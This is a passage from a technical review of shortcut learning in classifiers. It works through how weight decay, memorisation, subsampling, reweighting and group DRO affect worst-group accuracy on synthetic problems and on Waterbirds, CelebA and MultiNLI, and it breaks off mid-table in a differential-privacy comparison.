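Strong decay again favours whatever lowers the average loss most for a given norm. When all outputs are close to zero, the exponential loss has a slope of −1 on every example. A small unit then lowers the loss by the size of v times the average of y·max(0, w·x), and it costs λ|v|‖w‖. It is worth having only if that average, divided by ‖w‖, is larger than λ in size. There are three kinds of unit to compare:

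- A unit that reads only the shortcut scores p − ½, which is 0.45 for p = 0.95.
- A unit from the XOR network scores √2/4, or about 0.35, for any p.
- For p above 0.75, a unit that reads mostly x₁ and x₂ with some weight on x₃ does better than pure XOR. The best mixture scores ¼√(2 + (4p − 3)²), which is 0.41 for p = 0.95.

The shortcut's score overtakes the mixture's at exactly p = 0.875. Above that, only shortcut units survive under a range of strong penalties. Between 0.75 and 0.875, the first units to survive are mixtures, and they classify the minority correctly. At p = 0.75 or less, the best network does not use the shortcut at any penalty strength. The linear model in the four-point problem, by contrast, puts some weight on the shortcut at every positive λ unless p is exactly ½, so the selective penalty on units changes the result here.

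For p = 0.95, the same comparison shows how the network comes to rely less on the shortcut as λ falls. Shortcut units reduce the loss on majority examples and increase it on minority examples, so the majority's share of the total loss drops below 0.95. This share replaces p in the three scores, and mixed units become worthwhile once it falls to 0.875.

| λ | Units in the best network, p = 0.95 | Minority examples |
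|---|---|---|
| above 0.45 | none | output is zero |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | shortcut only | misclassified |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | shortcut and mixed | misclassified |
| 0.12 to 0.15 | shortcut and mixed | correct |
| below 0.12 | mixed only, with less and less weight on x₃ | correct |

At a moderate penalty, pure shortcut units disappear, so the shortcut is removed more literally than in the linear problem. These results describe the best network at each λ, which gradient descent may not find.

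### What gradient descent does

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network trained without weight decay can fail badly on the minority of examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. Their network trains on fresh examples at every step, with no decay in either the theorem or the simulations. The theorem covers extreme correlations, where the minority's share of the data shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. Within the training time that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority.

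The shortcut dominates because the network learns it first. Both features grow exponentially early in training, but the shortcut comes from a single input and gets an initial push about √d times larger. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they contribute almost no gradient, and the minority examples are too few to make up for it. This suppresses XOR, even though XOR could fit all the examples with a smaller weight norm.

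When the minority is a fixed share of the data, the failure appears to be temporary. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept responding to the shortcut, and the network went on to classify both groups correctly. In a simplified model of a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that once the shortcut weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of 2p(1 − p)·ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the majority's share of the data. The rate is 0.28 for p = 0.95 and 0.09 for p = 0.99, so cutting the minority from 5% to 1% makes the XOR weight take about three times as long to catch up.

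Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already observed the same persistence with harder rules in *Complexity Matters*. In one of their tasks, the core feature was the *parity* (the product) of ten ±1 inputs, and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. The shortcut faded when agreement was about 60%, but at high agreement it stayed in the network, in a group of units largely separate from those that computed the core feature.

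Qiu and colleagues' explanation uses the logistic version of the four-point loss, with one margin from the core units and another from the shortcut units. Before the network has learned the core feature, the shortcut margin that minimizes the loss is ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.94 for p = 0.95. They state that this margin would fall to zero if the core margin grew without limit, and they attribute the shortcut's persistence to finite training. Setting the slope of their loss to zero gives a different limit, ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the same 1.47 as before. So without a penalty, even endless training would only halve the shortcut margin, although the core margin would eventually become much larger.

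Unlike LaBonte and Muthukumar, they varied weight decay, repeating the training at several strengths besides their default of zero on these synthetic tasks. They report that at high agreement the shortcut persists with regularization too. This doesn't necessarily contradict the XOR calculation, since their core feature is a different function that requires its own weight norm, and the minimum of the penalised loss can retain some of the shortcut. Slow decay may also contribute. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.5, a decay strength of 0.01 would take about 350,000 steps, or more than 2,000 of their epochs, to halve a weight that no longer affected the loss.

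Retraining only the output weights avoids most of that wait, because it is a small convex problem. When Qiu and colleagues did this on the same biased data with a heavy L1 penalty, the model became more robust. On the parity task, the average output weight of core units rose from 1.6 to 3.6 times that of shortcut units. Retraining on balanced data raised the ratio to 57. In the four-point formula, likewise, a penalty at p = 0.95 leaves the shortcut with less weight than the core feature, and balancing the groups eliminates the shortcut.

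In one setting, theory shows that gradient descent with weight decay removes superfluous units. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, train a wide two-layer ReLU network to imitate a small one. They apply weight decay to both layers and halve its strength λ in stages. Once the loss is below a certain threshold, gradient descent recovers the small network, and in the limit every hidden unit either aligns with one of the small network's units or shrinks to zero. Decay matters during training because it stops units with similar directions and opposite signs from cancelling each other out.

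Weak decay would have to behave this way to remove the shortcut units in the XOR problem, but the theorem doesn't cover that problem. Zhou and Ge assume squared loss and Gaussian inputs, and they reach the low-loss region with a separate convex step in the middle of training. Before training, they also subtract the part of the label that is linear in the inputs, and they give the network an unpenalized linear term. The shortcut in the XOR problem is exactly such a linear part, so this preparation would remove it before decay had acted on it.

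## Linear classifiers that can memorise the exceptions

In the four-point and XOR calculations, the model could fit the exceptions only by using the core feature. A model with enough weights can memorise them instead, as in the bird example. The fit with the smallest norm can then be the shortcut plus a few memorised examples, in which case a weak penalty leads to the shortcut.

### What each feature costs

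Sagawa and colleagues (2020) study a linear classifier with core, shortcut and noise inputs. The core input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian whose mean is the label y and whose variance is σ_core². The shortcut input is also a single number, with variance σ_spu² and a mean of y in the majority groups and −y in the minority groups. The other N inputs are noise, each with variance σ_noise²/N, so an example's noise vector has a length of about σ_noise, however large N is.

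When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so the classifier can memorise one example by adding weight along its noise vector, with almost no effect on the others. Raising an example's margin by δ this way adds δ²/σ_noise² to the squared norm of the weights.

Proposition 1 bounds the norm of a fit that ignores the core feature. Such a fit has to memorise only the minority, so its squared norm is at most

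γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ_noise²

where n_min is the number of minority examples and the γs are constants. The proof builds a classifier with a shortcut weight of 1.3125 and raises each minority margin by about 2.61 through the noise. This gives roughly 1.72 + 6.81·n_min/σ_noise².

Any fit that ignores the shortcut has a squared norm of at least γ₃·n/σ_noise² (Proposition 2), where n is the size of the whole training set. The core feature is noisy. With σ_core = 1, it has the wrong sign on 16% of examples and is too small on many others. A model that ignores the shortcut has to memorise these examples in both the majority and the minority, so its squared norm grows with n.

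### Minorities of 10 and of 500

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with σ_core = 1, a shortcut without noise, and noise vectors of length 10. The classifier needs a weight of 1 on the shortcut, and memorising each exception adds 0.04 to the squared norm, as in the bird example. The total squared norm is therefore 1 + 0.04·n_min.

With the core feature alone, the best weight is about 0.58, which adds 0.33 to the squared norm. Making up the missing margins by memorisation adds another 4.7. The total doesn't depend on the size of the minority.

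| Minority examples | Shortcut plus memorisation | Core plus memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 21 | 5.0 |

The two penalties are equal when the minority has about 100 examples. Adding training data without adding exceptions makes the shortcut's penalty smaller relative to the core feature's. If the training set grew to 10,000 examples and still had only 10 exceptions, the penalty would be about 47 for the core feature and still 1.4 for the shortcut.

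With 10 exceptions, the fit with the smallest norm puts a weight of about 0.79 on the shortcut and 0.15 on the core feature, with a squared norm of 1.12. It classifies all 10 training exceptions correctly but gets practically every new minority example wrong. With 500 exceptions, the shortcut weight is zero and accuracy is 84% in every group, the highest possible using only a core feature this noisy.

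### A lower bound on the worst-group error

Propositions 1 and 2 compare two extremes, but Theorem 1 applies to the max-margin classifier itself. If N is large enough, its worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability under these conditions:

- The minority has at least 100 examples and makes up at most one in 2,001.
- The core variance σ_core² is at least 1.
- The shortcut variance is at most 1/(16 ln(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
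- The noise variance σ_noise² is at most n_maj/360,000.

The smallest qualifying dataset has 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, and its shortcut has a standard deviation of at most 0.06. These conditions are much stricter than those needed in the worked example.

The proof starts from the fact that the smallest-norm fit can't have a larger norm than the classifier from Proposition 1, which limits how much the fit can memorise. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorised if its noise contributes more than about 0.9 to its margin, and each memorised example adds at least 0.81/σ_noise² to the squared norm. The fit can therefore memorise at most about 6.81/0.81 = 8.4 majority examples for every minority example, or less than 0.5% of the majority.

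For the other 99.5% of majority examples, the combined contribution of the core feature and the shortcut must be positive. With σ_core = 1, the core values of these examples reach down to about −1.58, so the shortcut has to contribute more than 1.58 times the core weight. On a new minority example, that contribution has the wrong sign, so the classifier is right only if the core value exceeds 1.58. This happens 28% of the time, so the error is at least 72%. The theorem's lower figure of 2/3 allows for some noise in the shortcut.

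A model without noise inputs (N = 0) can't memorise anything. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for such a model, with σ_core = 1, a noiseless shortcut and one minority example in every 2,001, minimising the reweighted loss gives a worst-group error below 1/4 once the groups are large enough.

### Larger models on real images

Sagawa and colleagues tested the same idea by varying model size on two image datasets, with a reweighted loss throughout. In one of them, CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. They trained a ResNet10, a small convolutional network, at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test data. Wide networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%.

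On Waterbirds, a logistic regression model trained on 90 random features computed from a fixed, pretrained network had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell as the models grew on both datasets, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

A simulation with 3,000 examples varied one property of the data at a time. With 90% of examples in the majority and a core feature much noisier than the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, against about 55% for large models. Large models no longer did worse when the shortcut was replaced with noise centred on zero, and they beat all the small ones when the groups were balanced instead. This supports the norm argument, because after either change, relying on the shortcut no longer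 lets a model fit the training data with a smaller norm.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that trained networks contain a small set of neurons that strongly affects training accuracy on minority examples and barely affects it on the majority. These neurons play the same role as the noise weights in the linear model. Subramonian and colleagues conclude from their regression theory that when the number of features is close to the number of examples, the minority's error generally levels off at a higher value in large models.

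### Reweighting and subsampling

As the penalty shrinks to zero, reweighting still leads to the same max-margin classifier, because every example must have a margin of at least 1. In the case with 10 exceptions, reweighting shifts each exception's margin by only ln 99, or about 4.6, relative to the majority.

*Subsampling* randomly discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size, so the classifier has fewer examples to fit. In the same example, it leaves 10 majority and 10 minority examples. The shortcut now agrees with the label only half the time, so using it no longer reduces the norm. The smallest-norm fit has a core weight of about 0.14 and a shortcut weight close to zero. The classifier still relies heavily on memorisation, since the core feature supplies only about a seventh of each margin. But memorising 20 examples adds little to the norm, and the classifier uses the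 core feature on new examples. Its worst-group accuracy rises from nearly zero to 84%.

On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. On Waterbirds, subsampling kept 4.6% of the data. Increasing the model's size also lowered the worst-group error there after subsampling, but raised it with reweighting.

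Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, trace the benefit of subsampling to extreme examples. For two classes on a line, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples from each class. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 3.24, and the largest of 10 averages 1.54, so a class with 1,000 examples extends further than a class with 10 and pushes the boundary about 0.85 towards the smaller class. Subsampling makes the two classes extend equally far on average. If the data are uniform instead, both classes extend almost to their fixed edges, and discarding examples makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes. Subsampling can therefore waste data when the larger group's most extreme examples lie no further out than the smaller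 group's.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data, however small the margin, fails to be invariant to the shortcut. In the same setting, an algorithm that leaves some examples unfitted does achieve invariance. Subsampling is compatible with this result because the classifier doesn't have to fit the discarded examples. Reweighting combined with a strong L2 penalty also doesn't fit the training data perfectly.

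### Geometric skew

One objection to the account so far is that the shortcut is useful because the core feature is noisy. When the core value is ambiguous, the shortcut carries information about the label, so even the best possible predictor for the training distribution would use it. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore study tasks where the core feature completely determines the label.

In the four-point problem such a feature required a fixed norm, but real images differ from each other. Nagarajan and colleagues passed handwritten digits through 50,000 random features and computed the smallest norm that separates 0–4 from 5–9. This norm grew with the number of training images, both for the digits and for two classes of CIFAR-10. They suspect, but don't prove, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder images. In neural networks, the distance the weights moved from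 their starting values also grew with the dataset, although on CIFAR-10 it levelled off under Adam with a decaying learning rate.

Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest weight norm that fits all the examples using only the core inputs, and ‖w_min‖ the smallest that fits just the minority, which are the exceptions to the shortcut. Because the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, and this gap is the *geometric skew*. If the model uses the shortcut for the majority, it needs weights with a norm of only about ‖w_min‖ on the core inputs to fit the exceptions. These weights may be partly useful on new images, unlike weights that memorise the exceptions through pure noise, but the model has learned them from very few examples.

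With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a shortcut that takes the values ±1, the max-margin classifier's shortcut weight satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1

The lower bound is informative only for r below 1/4. It guarantees a shortcut weight of at least 0.5 at r = 1/16 and at least 0.8 at r = 0.01. With a weight of 0.5, reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by 1, enough to bring an example with a margin of exactly 1 down to the decision boundary. The upper bound limits the shortcut weight to 0.25 at r = 0.8 and to zero when there is no skew. In the full version of the theorem, which is simplified here, the lower bound also needs a large enough shortcut or a large enough ‖w_all‖. This is because a tiny shortcut would need too much weight, and if the core feature needs little weight, using the shortcut can't reduce the total by much.

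When Nagarajan and colleagues attached a shortcut to the digit features and reversed it at test time, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. They use the same reasoning to explain a more surprising failure on cat and dog photographs. They tinted 99.9% of the training images blue and the rest green, independently of the label, and a network tested only on green images lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. The difference between the blue and green channels contained a copy of the picture, which was enough to classify the blue images but changed sign on the green ones. The network could fit the 20 or so green training images separately, as exceptions.

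### A perfect core feature and a large shortcut

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) remove the noise from the core feature, so it equals the label. The shortcut equals B times the label on majority examples and −B times the label on k exceptions. The remaining d − 2 inputs are standard Gaussian noise, so each example's noise has a squared length of about d.

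The core feature alone now has a squared norm of 1, whatever the number of examples. The shortcut needs a weight of 1/B for the majority. If the noise vectors don't overlap, memorising the exceptions costs 4/d each, for a total of

1/B² + 4k/d

When this is below 1, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature does. A large shortcut makes the first term small, and many noise inputs per exception make the second term small.

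Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes this rigorous for overlapping noise. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for n > N₀ examples, if

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·ln(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k)

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier's shortcut contribution exceeds its core contribution. It then gets at most half of new exceptions right. The proof compares two groups of classifiers, those that rely more on the shortcut and those that rely at least as much on the core. It constructs one member of the first group and shows that every member of the second has a larger norm.

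The conditions on d depend only logarithmically on the number of examples, because the noise has to fit only the exceptions, while the shortcut fits the rest. A corollary therefore covers models with fewer inputs than training examples, if the exceptions are rare enough. This means the effect can occur without overparameterization, which was part of Sagawa and colleagues' explanation.

However, the proof's constants are very large. C₁ is about 5.6 million, so the corollary applies only to datasets of more than 100 million examples. The estimate 1/B² + 4k/d suggests that the effect begins at far smaller sizes, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

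Their main experiment doesn't establish it either. They trained a model on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and about 100 exceptions, then tested it on data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model fitted every training example but classified less than 40% of the test data correctly. But by the estimate above, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions requires a squared norm of 1.34, while using the core feature requires only 1. Overlap between the noise vectors can't reverse this order, so the max-margin classifier for these data relies more on the core feature. The trained model evidently hadn't reached that classifier, probably because of the slow convergence seen in the four-point problem.

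Theorem 2 shows that the max-margin classifier can use the shortcut because its margins may be unequal. It must give every example a margin of at least 1, but majority margins may be larger. If all margins must instead equal some positive number b, and there are fewer inputs than examples, the only solution puts a weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else. Any weight on the shortcut would make the majority's margins differ from the minority's, and random noise can't cancel that difference on every example at once. Puli and colleagues use this result to design loss functions that discourage large margins.

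### An explicit L2 penalty

In an appendix, Puli and colleagues tested whether an ordinary penalty would fix the problem. They increased d to 800, kept B at 10 and the number of examples at 1,000, and trained with AdamW at several strengths of weight decay.

- At a strength of 10⁻⁸, test accuracy was about 50%, better than without decay. The loss on new exceptions was still well above the loss on the majority, so the model was still using the shortcut.
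- At smaller strengths, the results were similar to those without decay.
- At larger strengths, accuracy was worse than without decay.

The improvement at a weight decay of 10⁻⁸ is hard to attribute to decay alone. Even at a learning rate of 1, decoupled decay that weak takes about 69 million steps to halve a weight that the loss doesn't affect.

The harm from larger penalties is easier to explain. Puli and colleagues point out that under a fixed limit on the weight norm, a shortcut ten times as large as the core feature lowers the loss more than the core feature does. The strong-penalty calculation from the bird example shows how large the effect is. The average of the label times the feature is 1 for the core and 10 × 0.8 = 8 for the shortcut. Multiplying each average by the size of its feature gives 1 and 80, so the shortcut contributes 80 times as much to the output. A model that followed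 the shortcut alone would score 10% on Puli and colleagues' test data.

With d = 800, the estimated squared norm of the shortcut solution is 0.51, below the core feature's 1. If this estimate is right, both a vanishing penalty and a strong one favour the shortcut. No strength of weight decay can then be relied on to remove the shortcut from a classifier trained on such data unless something else changes, such as the loss or the training examples.

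### What reverses the order

Four properties of the data determine which feature the smallest-norm fit relies on. The table starts from the worked example with 1,000 training examples. Each row gives the fit that minimises the total squared norm when the noise vectors don't overlap. A feature's contribution is the average amount it adds to the margin of a majority example.

| Core feature | Shortcut size | Exceptions | Noise length | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Accuracy on new exceptions |
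|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy (σ_core = 1) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.79 | about 0% |
| noisy | 1 | 500 | 10 | 0.58 | 0 | 84% |
| noisy | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 60% |
| exact | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 100% |
| exact | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0% |
| exact | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 100% |

When both features have the same size, removing the noise from the core feature is enough for the classifier to classify the exceptions correctly. Tripling the size of the shortcut reverses this. Halving the length of the noise vectors then makes the classifier use the core feature again, because memorising an example now adds four times as much to the weight penalty.

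Shorter noise vectors don't help in the same way when the core feature is noisy, because both solutions then require memorisation. Memorising an example takes larger weights when the noise vectors are shorter, and the core solution has to memorise hundreds of examples while the shortcut solution has to memorise only 10, so weight decay penalises the core solution more. The model then relies on the core feature only if it can no longer fit the exceptions at all and the loss gives them enough weight, as in Sagawa and colleagues' result for N = 0.

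*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) combines the two linear set-ups in a theorem that isolates the effect of having room to memorise. In the theorem, λ approaches zero slowly as the number of examples grows. If the noise inputs vanish, the classifier comes to rely only on the core feature. If the noise stays, has enough dimensions and is small enough relative to the shortcut, the probability that the classifier's answer on a new example matches the shortcut approaches 1. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases. In the paper's simulation, where the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, models with and without noise inputs both learned the shortcut first. The model without noise inputs then had to use the core feature to fit the exceptions, while the model with noise inputs memorised them instead.

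## Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

In the linear examples, reweighting the rare groups changes almost nothing under a weak penalty, but it matters when a strong penalty leaves some examples unfitted. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on large pretrained networks in 2019. On Waterbirds, the same increase in the L2 penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% under group DRO and lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3% under standard training, which minimizes average loss.

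### The three datasets

Waterbirds combines birds cut out of photographs in CUB, a dataset of bird species, with backgrounds from another collection. 95% of the waterbirds appear on oceans or lakes, and 95% of the landbirds appear in forests. CelebA is the collection of celebrity photographs used in the model-size experiments. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation became a shortcut because crowdworkers used words like "never" and "nothing" in many of the contradictions they wrote.

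| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

The shortcuts differ in how much they help predict the label. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists group sizes for CelebA which imply that 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the likelier answer. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one, but only 7% of all pairs contain a negation word.

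### Training on the worst group

Where ERM minimises the average loss, *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of L_g(w)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Training requires the group of every example, but the finished model doesn't need it at test time.

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1. At each step it draws an example from a random group g and does three things:

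1. It multiplies q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a step size.
2. It rescales the group weights so that they sum to 1 again.
3. It updates the network by gradient descent, with the example's gradient multiplied by q_g.

Group DRO increases the weight of groups with a high loss until their loss falls. If every training loss is close to zero, though, the group weights barely move and the gradients vanish, so the objective no longer changes the model.

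### Weak and strong penalties

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs, on the two image datasets. For MultiNLI they used BERT, a pretrained language model. They raised the ResNet50's penalty from the usual λ = 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. They also tried *early stopping*, which ends training after a few passes through the data. They stopped the ResNet50 after one pass and BERT after three.

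| Dataset and setting | ERM, worst group: training / test | Group DRO, worst group: training / test | Average test accuracy: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| CelebA, default | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
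| CelebA, strong L2 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, default | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

At the default settings, every model fits nearly all of its training set, and group DRO gains nothing on CelebA and less than one point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't improve results in this regime. Their Waterbirds figures don't quite fit that conclusion, since group DRO is 17 points ahead there with both models at 100% training accuracy.

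With the strong penalty, group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Under ERM, the same penalties lower worst-group accuracy by almost 39 points on Waterbirds and by 3.3 points on CelebA. The CelebA drop is within sampling error, because the test set has only 180 blond men and 3.3 points amounts to six photographs. Early stopping hurts ERM even more on the image datasets. Raising weight decay to remove the shortcut on Waterbirds, without changing the ERM objective, would have made the network rely on the shortcut more, while average test accuracy fell by less than two points.

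### Which examples go unfitted

Under the strong penalty, the ERM network on Waterbirds misclassifies 36 of the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land. Those 36 are 0.75% of the training set, so they have little effect on the average loss. Group DRO gives all 56 photographs enough weight to bring their loss down to that of the other groups.

Under the strong penalty, group DRO's average test accuracy is 2.3 points lower than ERM's on CelebA but higher on Waterbirds, where its average training accuracy is also higher. ERM can have the lower training accuracy because it minimises average loss rather than average error, and a large, confident margin on the majority can lower the loss by more than the exceptions raise it.

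In the bird example, a very strong penalty makes ERM misclassify a new waterbird on land, with an output proportional to −7.1, whereas reweighting cancels the background and gives +1. Group DRO gives about +0.55, which is correct, but the background still has some influence because the model memorises its training examples. Each training exception gets about 0.95 of extra margin from its own noise, so the exceptions have a lower loss than new photographs of the same kind. Group DRO therefore equalises the training losses with 47.5% of the weight on the exceptions instead of 50%. That small difference, multiplied by a large background, removes almost half of the core feature's contribution.

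In this example, the balance between bird and background under group DRO hardly depends on λ, because all exceptions are alike. A strong penalty helps group DRO when the core feature is noisy. In the noisy linear example with 10 exceptions in 1,000, the smallest-norm perfect fit gets almost every new exception wrong under any of these objectives. With a very strong penalty, a similar calculation gives an accuracy on new exceptions of 51% for ERM, 62% for group DRO and 84% for reweighting. If the shortcut is three times as large, the figures are 0%, 18% and 84%. The strong penalty helps the core feature because the model no longer has to memorise the majority examples on which that feature is too small.

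### Correcting for the gap that remains

Some memorisation remains in the real networks too. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, training and test accuracy differ by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Test accuracy in the smallest group is 84.6%, so the network must have classified all 56 of that group's training photographs correctly, even though the penalty prevents a perfect fit of the whole training set.

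Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, C = 2 did best in validation. It adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 to the loss for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss about 0.23 lower than the large group's. This raises worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowers average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the correction is too large, and the larger groups do worse. On CelebA, where the gaps are more even, the gain is 1.1 points.

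They also compared group DRO with reweighting that samples every group equally often. For each objective, they chose the penalty and stopping time that gave the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal draws | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, part of group DRO's lead may come from the adjustment, which the other objectives did not have. Without adjustment or early stopping, group DRO scored 84.6% on Waterbirds, below the 88.0% for equal draws. On MultiNLI, the adjustment played no part, and equal draws did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal draws overemphasise a rare group there at the expense of the others, and that group DRO avoids this because it follows the actual losses.

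Group DRO does not need perfect group labels. One CelebA experiment replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### BERT and the failure of L2

On MultiNLI, L2 didn't help. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than the unpenalised model's. The range was wide enough to include strong decay. With BERT's learning rate, and if these runs lasted 20 passes like the standard ones, a strength of 0.01 would shrink an unused weight by about 1% and a strength of 1 by about 70%.

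Stopping training after three passes through the data, by contrast, raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%. The two methods may differ because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, whereas stopping early leaves them near their pretrained values. Pulling BERT's weights towards zero may destroy useful knowledge before it prevents memorisation, though the experiments don't test this.

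### Larger models under a strong penalty

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiments on model size with a penalty of λ = 0.1. They had used λ = 0.0001 for the CelebA networks and no penalty for the logistic regression models on Waterbirds and simulated data.

- With reweighting, the strong penalty greatly reduced worst-group error in large models on all three datasets.
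- With ERM, worst-group error stayed as high as before or rose, whatever the size of the model.
- With subsampling, it was low either way.
- In models too small to fit the training data, the penalty made little difference.

The penalty did not fully cancel the effect of model size. On CelebA and the simulated data, the best reweighted model at λ = 0.1 was still small. At λ = 10, large models overtook small ones on the simulated data and Waterbirds.

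They also fixed the model at 10,000 random features and varied λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100. Reweighted models had their lowest worst-group error at a strong penalty that left some training examples misclassified, and their lowest average error with almost no penalty. Choosing λ by average accuracy would therefore select a penalty too weak to minimize worst-group error, which matters when there are no group labels to tune on.

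### Small norm or small gap?

The ResNet50 results fit an account based on weight norm less well than they seem to. At the default settings, weight decay had so little time to act that the "weak penalty" results are in effect results without a penalty. Waterbirds has 38 batches per pass, so 300 passes make about 11,400 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effective step by ten, λ = 0.0001 shrinks an unused weight by about 1% over the whole run. On CelebA the figure is 0.6%.

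The strong penalty shrank unused weights, by about two thirds on Waterbirds and about half on CelebA if those runs were equally long. But Sagawa and colleagues also had to choose a new learning rate for each λ because of the network's normalisation layers. With the strong penalty, the rate was 100 times lower on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA. A lower learning rate can itself limit how closely a network fits its data, and they report no run with the low rate and the weak penalty.

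The effect of early stopping is even harder to explain by the weight norm. One pass through Waterbirds takes 38 steps, in which the default decay shrinks a weight by only 0.004%. Yet after that one pass, group DRO reached 86.0%, slightly more than with the strong penalty.

Kulynych and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve the norm. They say that a training method has *distributional generalization* if the model behaves almost the same way on training and test data in every measurable respect, not only in average loss. Formally, for any function φ of an example and the trained model with values between 0 and 1, the expected values of φ on training examples and on new ones must differ by at most δ. If φ records errors in one group, for instance, the condition limits how much that group's contribution to the error can change between training and test.

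One way to guarantee this is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single training example can change the distribution of the trained model. The private version of gradient descent caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so the model can't memorise much about any one photograph. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the training-test difference is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ′)/(e^ε + 1), where ε and δ′ measure the privacy loss. A related result covers accuracy within each group.

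They trained networks on CelebA with and without this method, and with and without sampling the groups equally often. The results closely resemble those for L2.

| Training on CelebA | L2 experiment, worst group: training / test | Privacy experiment, blond men: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary objective, little or no regularization | 99.9 / 41.1 | 99 / 42 |
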